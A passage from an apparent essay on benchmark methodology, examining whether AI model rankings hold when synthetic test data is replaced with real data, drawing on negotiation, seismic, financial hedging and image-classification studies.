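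Changing the mix of tasks often makes little difference to the top ranks. *NFTBench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks involving NFTs, tokens that record ownership of digital items. Its top three models kept their places under three different weightings of the tasks, while Claude Haiku 5.5 moved from fourth to sixth. The researchers also removed each of 41 groups of related tasks in turn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost first place to Claude Opus 5.5 in only one case, and τ between each new ranking and the full ranking never fell below 0.92.

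Larger changes of subject affect rankings more. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) combines questions from 54 benchmarks and labels each question by topic and skill. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The researchers also assembled a test for a hypothetical legal chatbot from questions on law and reasoning. Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first and the smaller Qwen3-30B second on a general mix of questions, but the two swapped places on the legal test. On a test for a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two stayed the same as on the general mix.

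A benchmark's mix of topics matters more when models perform unevenly across those topics. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and found that cutting back over-represented topics changed overall scores substantially where models did much better on some topics than on others, but hardly at all where performance was more even.

Two suites can rank models differently even when their topics and difficulty match. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions on which some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, did better or worse than their general ability would predict. They kept the half of each benchmark's questions that showed this effect least, and weighted them to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty.

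The shortened benchmarks ranked the models much as the full ones did, with τ between 0.90 and 0.95. But in four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of close pairs (models from different families that had started within one percentage point of each other) swapped order. When Zheng and Yang instead kept a random half with the same mix, only 11% to 25% of close pairs swapped, so the shorter test alone can't explain the swaps. In the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third of close pairs swapped either way, so the choice of questions had no visible effect there beyond noise.

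A synthetic test suite with the same categories and price levels as a real catalogue could still rank two models with similar scores differently from tests built from the catalogue.

### Simulated and recorded seismic data

Researchers outside language modelling have made more controlled comparisons. Companies looking for oil and gas send vibrations into the ground and record the echoes, which software then has to clean up. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SPBENCH*, compared 24 neural-network methods for this work. For four tasks, they ranked the methods once on simulated recordings and once on recordings from the field:

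| Task | Kendall's τ | Scores on field data |
|---|---|---|
| Removing random noise | 0.73 | 70% of methods lost more than 1 dB |
| Filling in missing recordings | 0.49 | all lost, median 2.7 dB |
| Removing surface waves ("ground roll") | 0.38 | not reported |
| Separating overlapping recordings | 0.24 | all gained, median 5.6 dB |

The scores are in decibels, and a gain of 6 dB roughly halves the remaining error. Every method scored higher on the field data when separating overlapping recordings, yet the rankings agreed least on this task. The same method still ranked first on both datasets for this task, as it also did for random noise. For missing recordings, none of the top three methods on one dataset was in the top three on the other.

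These values of τ are imprecise. The published figures are consistent with about ten methods per task, and with ten methods a random order typically gives a τ about 0.25 away from zero. The difference between 0.49 and 0.38 could therefore be due to chance, and 0.24 is compatible with no relationship.

"Field data" also means something different in each task. For overlapping recordings, Liu and colleagues artificially overlapped separate real recordings, using a different pattern of delays than in the simulations. The low τ may come from that change in delays rather than from the real recordings. TERMS-Bench similarly changed the width of the price range when it introduced real prices. For surface waves, the correct answers on field data came from experts' processing, which may contain errors.

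Liu and colleagues retrained every method for each dataset, so unfamiliar data doesn't explain the disagreement. Testers don't normally retrain a language model before moving it from invented to real prices, so familiarity could add another source of interaction. The seismic figures are therefore not estimates of what would happen in bargaining.

Rankings also differed within the simulated data. When Liu and colleagues raised the surface waves from the weakest level to the strongest, τ between the rankings at those two levels was 0.42, about the same as between simulated and field data. One method, ResUNet, fell from first to seventh. The same comparison for random noise gave a τ of 0.75. So the strength and type of interference can affect the ranking as much as whether the recordings are real. Similarly, the hardest fifth of TERMS-Bench's invented negotiations changed the order of the models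 more than Amazon prices did.

Changing the scoring rule can reorder methods even when their output stays the same. In another task, methods had to mark when the first vibration reached each sensor. At one site, STUNet had the smallest average error, 2.3 time steps, compared with 15.6 for Attention UNet-L. But STUNet marked the right time step in only 24% of cases, while Attention UNet-L did so in 67%. Attention UNet-L had the larger average error because it was sometimes badly wrong, which STUNet rarely was. Of the eight methods with the smallest average errors, STUNet would rank last by exact hits.

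### Realistic prices and good decisions

If interaction determines whether an order holds, making invented scenarios statistically more realistic won't necessarily help. Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism*, a study of financial hedging. A bank that sells an option on a share index may have to pay out if the index rises, and it can offset this risk by trading the index. The researchers used artificial price histories to train programs to do this trading, then tested the programs on real prices of Japan's Nikkei 225 index from January 2023 to February 2026.

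The artificial histories came from four generators. The simplest, geometric Brownian motion, draws each day's return independently from a bell curve. Another was a neural network trained on the index's returns between 2018 and 2022. Its histories were closer to real prices on all eight of the researchers' measures, such as how often extreme moves occur and whether volatile days cluster.

Hashimoto and colleagues compared the generators in 12 combinations of trading program and task. Programs trained on the neural network's histories did better than those trained on the simplest generator's in eight combinations and worse in four. Across all 12, the neural network had the best average rank, 2.0 out of four. The simplest generator came second, at 2.5, ahead of two generators that were more realistic on most measures. Greater realism therefore helped somewhat but didn't reliably lead to better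 decisions.

According to Hashimoto and colleagues, what matters is whether an artificial market gives each trading strategy about the same risk as the real market. They define the compatibility gap as the largest difference between the two risks for any strategy the program could choose, and prove that:

extra risk ≤ training error + 2 × compatibility gap

The extra risk is how much worse the trained program does in the real market than the best available strategy. The factor of two arises because the artificial market can make the chosen strategy look safer than it is and the best strategy look riskier. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a generator can match every statistic on a finite list and still have a compatibility gap, if the list doesn't capture what determines a strategy's losses. In a separate experiment, they kept both markets fixed and varied only the task. The gap changed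 considerably from task to task, and larger gaps were generally associated with worse results.

These scenarios trained the programs, whereas a test suite only scores models. Similar arithmetic nevertheless applies to a ranking:

lead on real data = lead on invented data + (change in A's score − change in B's score)

A model stays ahead of a rival unless the rival gains on it by more than its lead. In TERMS-Bench, score changes ranged from +0.032 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to −0.112 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, a difference of 0.144. Any lead larger than that would have held between any two models, but the top ten models on invented prices were all within 0.097 of one another. No one could have predicted this range of changes from statistics about the prices, because it depends on how each model responds to them.

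## What a preserved ranking allows one to conclude

Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.5 on both versions of TERMS-Bench, by 8.8 points on invented prices and 9.2 points on Amazon prices. A firm that reads this may want to conclude that Opus negotiates better. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to check such conclusions, which they adapt from the theory of psychological and educational tests. On their account, a score isn't valid or invalid in itself. What can be valid is a conclusion that someone draws from the score with the help of further assumptions:

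scores + assumptions → conclusion

A broad conclusion usually takes several steps, each with its own assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of any one can leave the conclusion unsupported.

### From a score to a better negotiator

Four of the steps they describe apply to the two models:

| Step | Claim | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Opus would beat GPT-5.5 in new negotiations from the same program | The negotiations are independent of the models, come independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
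| Extrapolation | Opus would also win on other relevant bargaining tests | Results are stable across related tasks and data, and informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | Opus is better at negotiating | The tests capture the essentials of negotiation, cover its main kinds, and score what matters |
| Decision | A firm should use Opus | Choosing by score serves the firm's goals, treats groups fairly, and has no harmful wider effects |

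There is good evidence that Opus's lead generalises beyond the negotiations tested. The benchmark came out after the models, so they can't have trained on it. By the published margins of error, Opus's lead on invented prices is about eight standard errors. The 1,200 negotiations where a deal was possible reuse 600 sets of hidden draws, so they aren't fully independent, but even with half as many negotiations the lead would be almost six standard errors. The order of Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be generalised in the same way, because they were only 0.1 points apart.

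Opus kept its lead in the Amazon run, where the prices and products changed, which is evidence that the ranking extrapolates. But in the hardest fifth of the invented negotiations Opus scored 0.45 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.46, so the lead disappears when zones are narrow and time is short. The lead may also depend on the metric, since Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro came first on deal rate but twelfth on surplus. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, which alternatives are relevant depends on how broad a conclusion one intends to draw. A firm that always bargains with plenty of time and wide zones could therefore ignore the hardest fifth.

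The argument is weakest at conceptualisation. Zhang and colleagues describe TERMS-Bench as a negotiation in which the two sides take turns naming a single price, neither may take back a concession, and walking away is worth nothing to either. A purchasing manager also negotiates quantities, delivery dates and payment terms, can often buy from someone else, and may need the same supplier next year. A model earns full marks on surplus efficiency by pushing the supplier to the lowest price it would accept, which may be a poor way to treat a supplier the firm depends on. The two runs therefore support the claim that Opus is better at haggling over one price much more strongly than the claim that it is better at negotiating in general.

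To treat negotiating skill as a hidden trait, like intelligence in people, one also needs a theory that defines the trait and relates it to others, and test cases that sample the behaviour the theory links to it, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. A test can go wrong by leaving out part of the trait or by rewarding something irrelevant to it. The Amazon suite may reward something irrelevant, because its reference price always lies between the two limits when a deal is possible. A model that relies on that price scores higher because of how the limits were invented, but it could overpay a real seller who would accept much less.

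Freiesleben and Zezulka also agree with Sühr and colleagues (2025) that researchers should not simply give language models tests designed for people. It is unclear whether how a language model works can be compared with human thinking. A person who haggles well over price can probably also tell when a supplier is bluffing about a delivery date, but with a model, researchers have to test the second skill separately.

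### Why an order can outlast the scores

The evidence for trusting rankings more than scores comes mainly from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that accuracy fell on a rebuilt ImageNet test set, but the order of the models hardly changed. On one version of the new test set, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place. The top two swapped, but they had tied at 96.2% on the original.

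That replication changed little besides the photographs. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, point out that it kept the source of the pictures, the categories, the human labelling and the trained models. They set out to change all of these at once. Their dataset has 1,000 categories that don't appear in ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. A program picked the pictures by comparing web captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The pictures differ enough from ImageNet's that a classifier could tell which dataset a picture came from 97% of the time.

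Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new pictures. They fixed each design's tuning budget in advance to avoid nudging the results towards the order they might hope to find. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 design that started the deep learning boom, fell from 57% to about 40%, and that of the best design fell from 85% to about 60%. The best design was therefore about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

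Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that extrapolation from ImageNet fails for accuracy but largely works for rankings. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 designs on ImageNet and several other datasets, and found exceptions. Errors on four of the datasets correlated moderately or strongly with errors on ImageNet, but some of the best designs on ImageNet did extremely badly on three others. ImageNot may also have been an easier test for rankings than it appears, because it matches ImageNet's size and number of categories, and the nine designs tested on it cover a wide range of accuracy. However, Salaudeen and Hardt included some designs with very similar accuracies on ImageNet, and these also kept their order.

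Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*, an essay from a Stanford research group, treats the ImageNet replication as proof that a ranking can be preserved, but warns against reading it as a general law about benchmarks. That seems right. The replication makes a preserved ranking in bargaining less surprising, but it can't replace a test on bargaining.

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *ImageNot*, doesn't extend its result to today's language models either. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has the same title as his book on benchmarks, he asks whether one would prefer the better student or a worse one who had crammed for the exam. Benchmarks can't distinguish a better model from a worse one that was trained for the test when nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. The introduction to an October 2026 interview with him in Quanta Magazine, *He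 Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, summarizes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

### Models that prepared for different tests

*ImageNot* trained all nine designs on the same pictures before testing them. Language models differ in their training data, so one may rank higher on a test simply because it was trained on similar tasks. To correct for this, *Training on the Test Task* (2024) proposed briefly training every model further on the same examples of the task (fine-tuning) before comparing them.

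Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a large scale, with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark twice, once as released and once after fine-tuning each model on that benchmark's training questions. They then calculated Kendall's τ for all 276 pairs of benchmarks:

| Average Kendall's τ | As released | After equal preparation |
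|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Natural Questions and each other benchmark | 0.23 | 0.74 |

After fine-tuning, the share of model pairs that swap order between two benchmarks fell from 24% to 12% on average, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Some models' ranks changed a lot. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen1.5-14B ranked about 50th as released, just behind a GPT-2 model with around a fortieth of its parameters. After fine-tuning, it ranked about 14th.

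Among models with no earlier training to follow instructions, much of the common order existed before the fine-tuning, so it can't be explained only by fine-tuning making the models more alike. Ranking these models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning gave an average τ of 0.78 with the later benchmark rankings. For instruction-trained models, which most people use, the average was only 0.51.

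The shared ranking may also be less useful than 0.76 suggests. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings agree more easily across such a wide range. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, and it rose with the amount of compute used to train the model. The shared ranking therefore largely reflects training compute, so it is little help in choosing between two leading models of similar size.

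Nobody appears to have given models equal preparation before a bargaining test. One obstacle is that a suite like TERMS-Bench has no training questions, although the method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* doesn't need them. A bigger obstacle is that some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. It is therefore unclear whether Opus leads GPT-5.5 because it is stronger in general or because its training included more haggling.

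For a firm that will use a model exactly as sold, the reason for its lead hardly matters as long as the work resembles the test, because preparation is part of what the firm is paying for. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt likewise recommend testing models as released to judge whether they are ready for use, and after fine-tuning to judge their potential. The reason matters more to a firm that plans to fine-tune a model on its own purchasing records, because that fine-tuning could erase a lead that came from earlier training on similar tasks. It also matters for predicting performance on different tasks. A model trained to haggle over single prices would probably do well on both versions of TERMS-Bench but could still lose its advantage when negotiating a delivery contract.

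### One counterpart behind both sets of prices

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottlenecks TERMS-Bench finds come from the models rather than the invented prices. Every model faced the same counterpart, which supports part of this conclusion by ruling out differences in opponent difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues also have a way of locating a model's weakness. Because they wrote the counterpart's rules, they can calculate the best possible way to play against it. They can then replay the same negotiations while giving the model more information, and split its shortfall into three parts:

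shortfall = inference + uncertainty + control

Inference is the model's gain from receiving the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden traits instead of having to work them out. Uncertainty is its further gain from learning the traits themselves. Control is the loss that remains when it knows everything, which points to poor use of information. If a model bargains badly even after learning the seller's limit, urgency and stance, wrong guesses about the seller can't be the cause.

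However, all three parts are relative to one simulated counterpart. Zhang and colleagues say their ideal strategy is optimal for the simulator and "not a claim of human-optimal negotiation". Suppose a model acting as the buyer raises its bid for headphones in steps of $5. Many human sellers would find this normal, but the simulator classifies the buyer as rigid. Any surplus the model loses this way comes from a poor fit between the model and the simulator, but the diagnosis would still record it as a weakness of the model.

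Running the same test on Amazon prices can't reveal this problem, since both versions share the counterpart's rules, the turn-taking and the metrics. A model that happens to suit this counterpart gains in both, which pushes the two rankings together. The four-part model of a score shows how large the effect could be. As an illustration, suppose that the models' general bargaining ability has a spread of 0.03, their fit with the counterpart also 0.03, their fit with a set of prices 0.015, and noise 0.008. Between the two versions, ability and fit with the counterpart are both shared:

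correlation = (0.03² + 0.03²) / (0.03² + 0.03² + 0.015² + 0.008²) = 0.86

If people replaced the simulator, and fit with people were unrelated to fit with the simulator, only ability would be shared:

correlation = 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.03² + 0.015² + 0.008²) = 0.43

These spreads are made up, and the real fit with the counterpart could be much weaker. The ρ of 0.90 between the two versions is no evidence about that fit, because it would be high whether the fit was strong or weak. It does support the conclusion that the order of these models is fairly robust to changes in prices and product descriptions.

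None of the TERMS-Bench comparisons uses a human counterpart, so studies with people remain to be done. In the invented suite, a model's share of the zone has a standard deviation of roughly 0.27 from one negotiation to the next. If it were the same with people, about 140 negotiations per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point lead, while a three-point lead would take more than 1,200. People probably vary more than the simulator does, so these are minimum figures. A cheaper first step would be to keep the prices, swap in a simulated counterpart with different rules for concessions and acceptance, and see whether the ranking changes.

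### Picking a model, crediting it with an ability, forecasting a profit

Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to see which direction is better, and as a certificate, to show that a system is good enough. Problems arise when someone uses a number produced for one purpose to serve the other. Koyejo cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) in which practitioners in every setting used benchmarks to compare models, but those working on products and policy often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions.

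Picking one model from a short list is the least demanding use of a preserved ranking. The firm only needs the top-ranked model to be the best, or nearly the best, in negotiations like its own, and doesn't need to know how well it will do in absolute terms. An order that holds on both invented and Amazon prices is useful evidence for this. A mistake is also usually easy to correct, since the firm can try two or three models on small purchases before committing to one.

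First place is often the least certain part of a ranking, though. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 contest in which 160 submitted models predicted life outcomes for 15-year-olds. When the organisers redrew the test data at random, the winning model for school grades changed more than half the time. This hardly affected the contest's main finding that every model predicted badly, but it would matter to someone who wanted to use the winner.

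The decision step also involves effects that no score measures. If thousands of firms chose the same top-ranked model as their buyer, sellers would have a strong reason to study how it negotiates. In tests with invented prices, friendly messages seemed to lead models to concede too much. Sellers who found this weakness in a popular model could exploit it, and the model's lead might shrink because so many firms had relied on the ranking.

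Crediting a model with general negotiating ability requires more varied tests, and agreement between two very similar suites adds little evidence. The ranking would have to hold against human and machine counterparts, in negotiations over several issues, and in repeated dealings where reputation matters. Many of these cases have no simple formula for the right result, so testers may be tempted to let a language model judge it. According to Hardt's essay, such judges are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using some human judgments, but when the tested models are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

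Forecasting profit depends on the level of performance, which a ranking leaves out entirely. Suppose a wholesaler has 1,000 negotiations a year, a deal is possible in 600 of them, and the average bargaining zone is $200 wide. If the Amazon scores carried over, and the share a model captures didn't depend on the width of the zone, the yearly gains would be:

Opus: 600 × $200 × 0.710 = $85,200

GPT-5.5: 600 × $200 × 0.618 = $74,160

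If zones averaged $50, the ranking would be the same, but Opus's advantage would shrink from about $11,000 to less than $2,800, which a higher running cost could easily cancel. Nobody outside the wholesaler's business knows how wide its zones are, and the wholesaler may not know either, since suppliers don't reveal their limits.

Rankings of models also omit the wholesaler's own staff. If its buyers already capture 75% of the zone, they gain $90,000 a year, and replacing them with the top-ranked model would lose $4,800 of that before any savings on wages. A test based on real outcomes, such as RehearsalBench's 33 organisational changes, is closer to the evidence a forecast needs, but it tests forecasting, not bargaining. To test bargaining, the wholesaler could randomly assign comparable purchases to the model and to its staff, then compare the prices they pay. This would show which saved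 more money, even if the wholesaler didn't know any supplier's limit.
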